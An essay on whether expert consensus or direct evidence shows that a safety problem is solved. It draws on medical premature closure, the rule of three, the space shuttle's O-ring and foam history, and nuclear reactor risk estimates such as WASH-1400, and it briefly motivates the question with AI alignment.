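# Expert Consensus and Evidence as Signs That a Safety Problem Is Solved

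## What it means to know that a safety problem is solved

Scientists and engineers sometimes declare that a hard safety problem is solved. They may say that a type of reactor will not melt down, that a drug prevents sudden deaths, or that a disease is gone. Most people affected by the result cannot check the work. They can ask how many relevant experts accept the claim, or what tests, records and proofs support it, but the two answers sometimes conflict.

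The question of how to know that a safety problem is solved now comes up in artificial intelligence. Some people in the field describe alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, as nearly solved. A 2025 public statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Important decisions may therefore depend on how reliable such a consensus would be. Older fields have faced the same question and have longer records to learn from.

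### Harm, conditions and rate

A safety problem is the task of keeping a stated harm below a tolerable rate under stated conditions. For example, an engineer who calls a footbridge safe might mean that its chance of collapse is below one in a million per year, with a crowd on the deck and in any wind short of a once-a-century storm, provided that someone inspects the steel every two years. Calculations, load tests and the history of similar bridges can support or undermine that claim.

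Whether a footbridge is safe depends on the harm, the conditions and the acceptable rate of harm, so someone has to specify all three before the question can be answered. A bridge that meets one standard may be unsafe if the harm in question is people slipping on the deck in frost, if a loaded van drives onto it, or if the town will accept only one chance in a hundred million. Engineers can use evidence to estimate how often a bridge of this kind falls down, but evidence can't determine what rate is acceptable, so the town has to decide that.

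The problem is solved if the harm stays below the rate under those conditions. Knowing that it is solved also requires evidence good enough to tell a solved problem from an unsolved one that has not caused harm yet.

### What counts as a consensus

Expert consensus means agreement on a claim by nearly all members of the relevant research community. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent* reviews the dispute over how much dissent a consensus can survive. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker allows none among experts. Miller holds that somebody will always dissent in a large enough community, and that a consensus exists once the view is well institutionalised and the dissent is marginal. For example, the field plainly has a consensus that HIV causes AIDS, though a few scientists deny it. The definition used here follows Miller in saying "nearly all" because Tucker's standard would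 leave almost no large field with a consensus on anything.

Majority support is a much weaker sign than consensus. If 60% of bridge engineers accept a design, the 40% who don't may be the ones who have found a flaw. Unanimity is stricter than consensus, but not obviously a better sign. Dellsén (2021) argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a layperson often has stronger evidence for a theory when a noticeable minority of experts rejects it or is unsure than when virtually nobody disagrees. The paper's example is the theory that humans are causing global warming, which around 97% of climate scientists accept.

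An organisation can issue an official position even when its members disagree. Miller cites the philosopher John Beatty, who argues that expert bodies sometimes hide internal disagreement to protect their reputation or the public's trust in science. Miriam Solomon, another philosopher in Miller's review, argues that the consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health were usually badly timed, because they took place either before there was enough evidence or after the evidence was so clear that nobody needed a consensus statement. Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply that such panels answer practical questions that never come up in ordinary research. That seems a fair defence of holding the conferences, but it gives an outsider no reason to treat a panel's statement as a measure of how many experts in the field agree.

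People can also agree less than they appear to. Steve Fuller, whom Miller also discusses, distinguishes a consensus in which people share standards of evidence from an accidental one, in which each person holds the belief for private reasons and may even understand the question differently. Safety claims are prone to accidental consensus. Ten engineers may all tick "safe" on a form about the footbridge while some are thinking of collapse, some of frost, and one of a much higher tolerable rate than the rest. In that case, there is no single claim that all ten accept, even though they gave the same answer.

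### Direct evidence and evidence from agreement

Direct evidence consists of the tests, operating records, proofs and measurements that bear on the claim itself. A load test is direct evidence about the footbridge. Evidence from agreement is the support a claim gets from experts accepting it. Philosophers call this second-order evidence, because it is evidence about what the direct evidence shows. Someone who learns that every bridge engineer in the country would happily walk across the footbridge has evidence that it is safe, even without seeing any measurements.

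How much people can learn from engineers' agreement that a bridge is safe depends on what the engineers did before they agreed. Beatty points out that researchers may agree on a theory only because they trust one another's results, without anyone having tested it rigorously. If a thousand engineers accept that the bridge is safe because of one load test, the direct evidence is still that one test, plus whatever checking the engineers did themselves.

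Expert consensus and direct evidence can favor different theories. The historian Naomi Oreskes defends the consensus on climate change by pointing to the theory's merits: the observations that support it, its successful predictions, its survival of attempts to refute it, the convergence of different types of evidence, and how much it explains. Miller objects that the agreement itself adds nothing to this defense. If only a minority held the theory with these merits, and the majority held a rival without them, Oreskes would have to side with the minority. That is surely the right result for a reader who can judge the merits, but an outsider often cannot, and has to rely on who agrees and how they came to agree.

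### Premature closure

Premature closure means ending inquiry into a problem before the evidence warrants it. The term comes from medical diagnosis. In *Premature conclusions in diagnostic reasoning*, Voytovich, Rippey and Suffredini (1985) used it for a fault they observed when physicians, residents and students drew up problem lists from written cases.

*From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) discusses a case in which doctors came to treat a provisional diagnosis as certain. A 44-year-old man came to hospital with headaches and trouble finding words. Scans showed masses in his brain, and a biopsy suggested vasculitis (inflammation of the blood vessels), which his doctors adopted as a provisional diagnosis. He felt better on steroids and a second drug. Over the next months, repeated scans showed the masses growing, but by then his doctors thought of the diagnosis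 as certain and the chart listed it that way, and nobody reopened it. Four months after his first visit, he returned disoriented and struggling to speak and to understand speech. A second biopsy found glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

The team had treated his improvement on steroids as confirmation of the diagnosis. But steroids relieve symptoms in many conditions, including brain tumours with swelling around them, so his improvement was very weak evidence of which disease he had. The pathologist had also been less sure than the treating doctors realised.

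Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, tried to observe the process in an experiment. They gave 58 medical students 12 written cases, some with a conspicuous but misleading detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, average accuracy was 0.27 without the detail, 0.17 when it came at the end of the case and 0.11 when it came at the beginning. Only the early detail made the students read significantly faster (0.44 seconds per word against 0.49), as one would expect if they had already made up their minds. The evidence is only suggestive, because the instructions told the students to work quickly and that first impressions are often correct, and faster reading could also mean that they were skimming for confirmation.

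The term, when applied to a research community, refers to when people stop investigating. A field that stops too early may still be right, but only by luck, and an outsider who relied on its conclusion would also have been right by luck.

### How disputes end

Students of scientific controversy use "closure" for the end of a dispute, whatever brought the end about. Engelhardt and Caplan (1987), in *Scientific Controversies*, gathered essays on the subject around four public disputes, two of which concerned safety standards in the workplace and nuclear power. The opening chapter, Beauchamp's *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), warns that a controversy can terminate short of a final resolution, and short of the truth. Beauchamp's typology, as Vallverdú (2005) reports it in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, has five kinds of ending:

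- Sound argument: the evidence and the reasoning from it answer the question.
- Consensus: the parties accept that the results are good enough to stop, although no argument has been decisive.
- Procedure: the parties work through steps that they fixed in advance, and the dispute ends when the steps do.
- Negotiation: the parties strike a bargain that suits their interests.
- Loss of interest, or "natural death": researchers move on to other problems and leave this one unresolved.

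Only sound argument guarantees that the evidence settled a debate. A debate that ends through a vote, a bargain or a change of fashion may reach the right answer, but it could have reached the wrong one and ended just as quietly.

Vallverdú uses the history of artificial sweeteners as a test case. In 1969 the United States banned cyclamate after studies in rats. Within 72 hours, authorities in Sweden and Finland were preparing to follow without having run any tests of their own. Three governments were moving to the same conclusion on one country's findings, which Vallverdú calls closure by imitation. European governments that had banned saccharin allowed it during both world wars, when sugar was scarce, and banned it again between the wars. Their policy changed with the sugar supply, so it was not a reliable sign of whether saccharin was toxic.

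Some sociologists go further and doubt that testing ever closes a dispute. Martin and Richards (1995) describe this constructivist view, which holds that controversies end because a scientific community puts pressure on its members. They illustrate it with the claim by the chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron that ten grams or more of vitamin C a day can control or ease cancer. The Mayo Clinic ran two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and both were negative. The orthodox view is that these trials refuted the claim. Constructivists argue instead that the clinic's researchers designed the trials around their own idea of how a cancer drug should work, and that the dispute ended because opponents denied Pauling a platform and blocked further trials.

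The constructivists are right that a community can shut a discussion down, and that from outside this may look much like winning the argument. But the trials are still evidence, even though the losing side also lost its platform. People can still argue about whether the trials tested the vitamin under the conditions that Pauling and Cameron had in mind, and a reader can look for the answer in the trial protocols.

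### Why "safe" is harder to establish than "dangerous"

Suppose the tolerable rate for some harm is one failure in a million uses. A failure within the first thousand trials is strong evidence that a system does not meet this standard, because a system that did would have only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing that early. A thousand trials without a failure are much weaker evidence that the system meets the standard.

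How much less follows from a short calculation. Let p be the true chance of failure in one trial. The chance of getting through one trial is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Now find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

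p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure would have been above 95%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death can rule out only death rates much above 3%.

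A thousand clean trials are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the tolerable rate of one in a million. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trials, or more than eight years of testing at a thousand a day. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total.

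The rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble later use. Suppose the thousand trials consist of opening each of ten valves a hundred times, and valves fail only because of factory defects. Most of the information then comes from having tested ten different valves, and the bound for ten trials is about 26%. If the testers worked in summer but the valves must open in frost, even a large number of trials may not help estimate the winter failure rate.

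*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes a different criticism, that an upper bound leaves out what people already know. A deliberately cautious figure can also cause problems when someone uses it in a further calculation. The paper recommends that analysts use all the available information to form a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the trials begin, and then update it on the results.

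This is sound advice, and for a familiar kind of footbridge it is hard to see how else an engineer could proceed. But nearly all the confidence then comes from the prior rather than the tests. Suppose the prior is equivalent to a million trials without a failure. The upper bound on the probability of failure is then about 3 in a million before any testing, and a thousand real trials without a failure lower it by only about a tenth of one percent. If the prior is based on the records of thousands of similar bridges, it is direct evidence. For a system with no such records, it has to come from theory and expert judgement, so an outsider who wanted to know whether to trust the experts still has to rely on them.

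## The space shuttle: official risk figures and the flight record

NASA flew the space shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two flights killed everyone on board. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. That estimate gives a rate for a specific harm, and the flight record is long enough to check it.

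### Where the official figures came from

In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the NASA researcher Harry Jones traces the shuttle's risk figures to the moon programme. A formal risk analysis had given the Apollo missions less than a 5% chance of success. NASA's administrator feared that numbers like this would do "irreparable harm" and stopped the analyses. After Apollo succeeded, NASA concluded that such calculations were too pessimistic and that careful design was enough.

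NASA still had to produce risk figures for the shuttle, because it planned to launch Galileo, a spacecraft that carried plutonium. The first study found that the greatest danger came from the solid-fuel boosters, which had historically failed about 1 time in 40. NASA decided to assume 1 in 1,000 instead, or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force objected that these numbers had "no quantitative justification at all" and estimated a rate of roughly 1 in 100 from the boosters' record. NASA's Johnson Space Center did its own analysis and put the probability of a booster failure at 1 in 100,000.

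After the first test flights, NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle. According to Big Think, it gave later crews no means of escape because it expected the test flights to resolve every unknown. In January 1986, it put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on board.

NASA's official estimate of the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. The physicist Richard Feynman examined the estimate in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, written for the Rogers Commission, which the president appointed to investigate the loss of Challenger. Working engineers told Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets.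 He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

### The O-ring record

Each booster consisted of steel segments, with two rubber O-rings at each joint to hold back the hot gas inside. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, expected the gas to touch the rings. The Rogers Commission's *An Accident Rooted in History* describes how they responded when it did.

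The first warning came in 1977, four years before the shuttle flew. Thiokol had calculated that pressure would tighten the joints, but a test showed them opening. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then drafted two memos objecting to the design, and the Commission found no reply to either. The first memo warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure.

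On the second flight, in November 1981, gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). The shuttle landed safely. Marshall left the damage out of its problem-tracking system, and nobody reported it to the top-level review before the next launch.

When inspectors found more erosion after the tenth flight, in February 1984, Thiokol cited its calculation that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring had still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. NASA relied on this 5% difference to clear the next flight, while accepting that some erosion might occur.

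In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Gas blew past primary O-rings in both boosters, and for the first time heat reached a secondary O-ring. Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

That April, a primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed. It eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and only the secondary ring, which also eroded, held the gas in. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which should have stopped flights until somebody fixed the problem or showed that it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for each of the next six flights. He reasoned that the pre-launch leak check had used too little pressure to detect the bad seal, so a higher-pressure check would prevent a repeat. But higher pressure also blew holes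 in the putty that shielded the rings. Ring damage had appeared in the joints between the booster segments on only one of the first nine flights, but it appeared there on more than half of the missions after NASA raised the leak-check pressure.

Marshall closed the erosion problem on paper before it was fixed. In December 1985 it asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more, and Thiokol's Brian Russell asked to close the erosion problem while the company's task force was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy called the entry an error, but because of it the constraint did not come up at the review for that flight.

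Officials had also argued that the safety factor was three, because the O-rings had eroded only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. A safety factor covers loads or flaws beyond what the designers expect, and the designers of the O-rings had expected no erosion.

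The sociologist Diane Vaughan called the process "normalization of deviance". People justify accepting a result that should alarm them, and when nothing terrible happens, it becomes the baseline for judging the next one. The Commission concluded, according to the Marshall history *Power to Explore*, that managers had known or should have known that the joints were hazardous. Vaughan, however, found that they had followed the rules, granted waivers through the standard process and sincerely thought the risk acceptable, as Jones reports. Some of them still defended the decision after the accident. If Vaughan is right, the managers' honesty did not prevent the accident, and anyone who had questioned them closely in 1985 would have been reassured.

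### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that temperatures at the launch site would drop to the low twenties Fahrenheit (about −6°C) overnight. The Rogers Commission's *The Contributing Cause of The Accident* reconstructs the conference call that followed. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with rings colder than 53°F, the lowest ring temperature on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer on the company's seal team, explained that cold, stiff rubber would be slower to fill the gap. In Thiokol's bench tests, a ring at 100°F kept contact with the moving metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

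NASA reasonably replied that gas had also blown past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify the concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation, though he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the rule might keep the shuttle from flying until April.

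The flight records held better evidence about temperature than anyone presented that night. The managers compared only the flights with ring damage, which were spread fairly evenly between 53°F and 75°F. When the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage. Challenger's rings were at about 31°F when it launched, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight in the record.

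Thiokol's team left the call to confer. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch, and by Boisjoly's account no engineer spoke in favor of it. A senior vice president, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers decided to recommend launching. Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that its motor was ready. That night, Lund said, they were trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. There had been no flights below 53°F, so nobody could have proved either claim, and the outcome depended on who had to supply the proof.

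When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The next morning Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard that Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of the shuttle programme, told the Rogers Commission that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. The commission's *The Silent Safety Program* notes that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Its *The Cause of the Accident* attributes the loss of the shuttle to failed seals in a joint of the right booster.

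### What the flights could show

Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. After 24 flights without a loss, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk near 12%, or about one loss in every eight or nine flights. NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss to bring that bound down to 1 in 100,000. The 24 successes were also only weak evidence for the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 over the engineers' figure of 1 in 100. A shuttle with a 1-in-100 risk has a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, and one with a 1-in-100,000 risk is almost certain to, so the record was only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' figure. NASA also could not learn from those flights how the rings would behave at 31°F.

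The shuttle's near misses were more informative about its risk than its successes. Feynman pointed out that a risk of 1 in 100,000 would have produced a string of perfect flights, while a much larger risk would cause troubles and near failures early on. The shuttle's flights had many such problems.

The final record was two losses in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. At the engineers' rate, the expected number of losses is 1.35, and the chance of two or more is about 39%. At the managers' rate, that chance is about one in a million.

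NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) combined the agency's then-current risk model with 30 years of flight experience to estimate how dangerous the shuttle had been at each stage. The estimate was 1 in 12 for the first flight, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014), and 1 in 90 for one of the last missions, according to Orr (2015). Florida Today, quoted in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011), gave slightly different numbers from a NASA internal study, with a risk of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Both sets of estimates make the early flights roughly ten times as dangerous as the engineers had thought.

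These figures may be somewhat too high. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the shuttle had only an 8% chance of completing its first 24 flights without a loss, so either NASA was lucky or the model, which analysts built knowing about both accidents, overstates the early danger. Hindsight accounts for much of the gap. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed analysis just before Challenger's last flight would have found only about a fifth of the true risk, because the rest came from hazards that people did not yet know about or take seriously enough.

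Experience alone did not make the shuttle much safer either. Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not addressed its main causes, and that it dropped substantially only after the accidents.

### Columbia

NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, which helped cut the total risk by about 40%, according to the later estimate. It then flew 87 missions without a loss. On many of them, insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the orbiter, whose heat shield had to survive re-entry. According to Johnson (2012) in *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report*, the second mission after Challenger returned with the worst tile damage NASA had seen. In the late 1990s NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, and the number of debris strikes rose. Benjamin and colleagues estimated that this raised the total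 risk by about 80%. A 1998 NASA analysis put the risk at 1 in 234.

In 2003 a piece of foam breached Columbia's left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, whose report Jones summarises, found the same failure as before, in that managers had come to regard foam strikes as normal and discounted engineers' doubts because the engineers had no hard evidence of danger. The Board judged that the reforms after Challenger had been ineffective and that the safety staff still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. Johnson likewise describes how safety funding fluctuated with accidents and periods of success.

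NASA estimated risk more accurately after Challenger, but it still did not treat unexpected damage as a warning when the crew came home safely. Its 1998 estimate was about a quarter of the actual loss rate through Columbia (two losses in 113 flights), a far smaller error than its managers had made before Challenger. In 2004 it set up a separate technical authority for safety, which gave dissenters a better route of appeal. The remaining 22 flights all returned safely, but they are weaker evidence of safety than the 24 successful flights before Challenger.

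### Whose agreement it was

One could object that the shuttle has no bearing on expert consensus, because experts never agreed on its risk. Engineers close to the hardware had warned about the joints for eight years, and working engineers estimated the risk at a thousand times the managers' official figure of 1 in 100,000.

That is right about the official figure and the launch decision, but the engineers also disagreed with one another. Feynman collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a failure. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, said 1 in 10,000, engineers at Marshall said 1 in 300, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly within the temperature range of earlier flights. A poll of engineers in 1985 would have given the public a far more accurate estimate than NASA did, though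 probably still too low.

No such poll existed. Outsiders had NASA's figure but could not tell from it whether the engineers agreed. Even Lucas, who ran the center responsible for the boosters, heard "unanimous" on the morning of the launch. The strength of an official statement as evidence depends on what the organisation would have announced if its experts had disagreed. Jones describes a programme that was often under threat and won support by exaggerating what the shuttle could do. Feynman suspected that managers either wanted to protect their funding or believed the figure because they did not talk to their engineers. In both cases NASA would have given the public much the same figure however dangerous the shuttle was, so it was almost no evidence of safety. Outsiders would have done better to start from two facts that did not depend on NASA's assurances: about one rocket launch in 25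 had failed, and the shuttle had flown only 24 times.

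## Nuclear reactors: calculated accident rates and tested expert judgement

NASA stopped calculating the risk of its moon missions when its administrator feared the effect the numbers would have. In the 1970s, American nuclear regulators, by contrast, tried to calculate the risk of an accident that had never happened at the type of plant they were studying.

The calculated accident rates were for core melts. A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because its radioactive atoms continue to decay. If the cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and may release radioactivity into the surroundings. Engineers state the risk per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year.

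### One in a million

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States, polled experts and put the chance of a major accident at about one in a million per reactor-year. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how hard this figure was to check. In the mid-1960s a contractor with sparse operating data could conclude only that a major accident would happen no more often than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate, which combined failure data with judgement, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The AEC published neither estimate at the time.

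Experts differed just as widely about individual failures. General Electric estimated the odds of a reactor failing to shut down when it needed to at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, an adviser at the AEC, called that figure "nonsense", and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain estimated the odds at between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000.

The AEC wanted a better estimate of accident risk, partly to persuade a sceptical public, and hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to produce one. In May 1973 he gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for the probability of a core melt with serious health consequences. His team had done little of the detailed analysis by then, but the estimate matched what the commissioners already believed, and they let the study go ahead.

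### How the study calculated the risk

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400, in 1975, just after it took over the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory work. About 60 people had worked on the study for three years. They could not estimate the rate of core melts by counting them, because plants of the type they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the rule of three, that record was consistent with a rate as high as 1.5% per reactor-year. The team therefore divided the accident into smaller failures, of pumps, valves and people, for which industry had more data.

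An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches at each safety system that should respond, according to whether the system works or fails. The chance of following any path is the rate of the first event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way. Here is a small tree built from the study's figures for a leak through a hole between half an inch and two inches wide, in a reactor that keeps its cooling water under high pressure:

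- A leak of this size happens about once in 1,000 reactor-years.
- Emergency pumps should then inject fresh water. They fail about 9 times in 1,000, and the core melts. This path has a rate of 1/1,000 × 9/1,000, or 9 in a million reactor-years.
- If the injection works, the plant must later switch to recirculating the water that has already leaked out. This fails about 6 times in 1,000, and the core melts. This path has a rate of about 1/1,000 × 6/1,000, or 6 in a million reactor-years.

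The two paths add up to 15 core melts per million reactor-years. The team combined the uncertainties statistically and got a total of about 20 per million for these leaks.

Figures such as "9 times in 1,000" came mostly from fault trees, which work backwards from a system's failure to its possible causes. In the study's example, the safety systems lose power if either the alternating current or the direct current fails. The alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's diesel generators are both out. If the grid is down with probability 5% and the generators fail 2% of the time, the chance that both are out is 5% × 2%, or 1 in 1,000. If the direct current also fails 1 time in 1,000, the chance of losing power is the sum of the two, about 2 in 1,000.

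That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are independent. If one grid failure in ten has a cause, such as a flood, that also disables the generators, the chance of losing both rises to about 6 in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. An analyst who overlooks one can calculate a probability that is far too low even if every component's failure rate is right.

Adding up all the paths gave an average of about 1 core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with an upper bound of about 1 in 3,300. This average was 50 times the one in a million that experts had long accepted without working out which accidents would cause a core melt. Wellock writes that the result surprised even Rasmussen, and that the draft's similar figure of 1 in 17,000 "broke the spell" of the older number. Regulators had concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe, but the team found that such breaks accounted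 for only about a tenth of the risk, and that small leaks, human error and common-cause failures mattered more.

The executive summary was more reassuring. It put the chance of 100 reactors causing an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. According to Wellock, these comparisons grew out of a section that James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who strongly supported nuclear power, had added to the plan. The comparisons set a highly uncertain calculation beside well-measured risks, such as plane crashes.

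### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

After critics attacked the study, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to lead a review by a group that included past critics and defenders. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) praised the use of event trees and fault trees but found many of the calculations poor. The reviewers could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that its error bounds were "greatly understated". Rasmussen's team had claimed accuracy to within a factor of five. The reviewers thought the factor should be larger but could not say how much larger.

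For example, Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of one of the team's procedures "boggles the mind". The team used it to estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. It had data suggesting that a single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If rods fail independently, all three fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures spread to every rod, all three fail 1 time in a million. The team had no evidence for a value between these bounds, so it took their geometric mean, which is 1 in a billion. An ordinary average of the same bounds is about 1 in 2 million, or 500 times higher.

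The team had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. Some of its errors exaggerated the risk. For example, it gave operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, as the crew of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had done during a fire in 1975.

The nuclear industry's analysts disagreed about the direction of the error. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the average risk in WASH-1400 was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst less than four times too low, but that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. These analysts thought reactors were safer than the study implied, but they agreed with Lewis that WASH-1400's authors had been overconfident.

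On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted the review's findings in a policy statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The commission withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not consider the study's estimate of overall risk reliable. It still supported wider use of the method.

On 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal supply of cooling water. A relief valve opened to release pressure and then stuck open, so water kept escaping as if through a small leak. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the core melted, although little radioactivity escaped from the plant.

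Rasmussen's team had identified both small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. According to the NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), Rasmussen's method had seemed finished for two months, but the accident revived it because official inquiries called for more risk assessment.

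The accident also suggests that the study's central estimate of the disputed total, one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, was too low, though a single accident can't prove this. American commercial reactors had run for at most about 500 reactor-years by then. At the central estimate, the chance of a core melt that early is about 2.5%, and at the study's upper bound it is about 14%.

### The accident record

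Three accidents have destroyed the cores of five large power reactors: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986, and three at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. The world's power reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, so the rate is about one destroyed core per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting Fukushima as one accident, because a single disaster struck all three reactors, gives about one accident per 6,700 reactor-years. Including earlier partial meltdowns in smaller or experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise both rates.

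The table gives the chance of seeing at least three separate accidents in 20,000 reactor-years if a claimed rate were true of every reactor.

| Claimed rate per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,300 (upper bound in WASH-1400) | 6 | 94% |
| 1 in 20,000 (central figure in WASH-1400) | 1 | 8% |
| 1 in a million (the older belief) | 0.02 | about 1 in 750,000 |
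| 1 in 10 million | 0.002 | about 1 in 750 million |

Officials of India's nuclear power company have quoted the rate in the last row, 1 in 10 million, for the reactors at Kudankulam. Raju (2016), in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents*, compares the industry's calculated rates with the accident record and finds that the record rules them out at a very high level of confidence. Raju adds that debates over who should pay for accidents indicate that the industry privately agrees.

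Defenders of the calculations object that the record combines very different reactors. The Chernobyl reactor was a Soviet design without the strong containment building of Western plants, and Rasmussen's team studied only American reactors cooled by ordinary water. Reactors in the United States have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one core melt. If the risk were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one melt in that time would be about 22%, so the American record on its own gives little reason to reject the study's figure.

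Safety has also changed over time. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, published by Scientists for Global Responsibility, counted nuclear accidents that cost more than 20 million dollars. Their frequency dropped substantially after Chernobyl and then stayed about the same. A rate averaged over all decades will therefore overstate the risk of costly accidents at today's plants. Core melts, however, are too rare to show whether their rate fell as much.

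Pooling matters less for the lowest calculated accident rates. Raju finds that the conclusion holds under any reasonable assumption about how safety standards varied across regions and periods. The Fukushima reactors are also hard to dismiss as a foreign design, because they were of an American type similar to one that WASH-1400 covered. An earthquake cut the plant off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded the backup generators. Rasmussen's team had considered earthquakes and "tidal waves" and judged them unlikely to affect the overall risk, because designers had to allow for them. Japanese engineers had also allowed for a tsunami, but the one that hit was higher than they had planned for.

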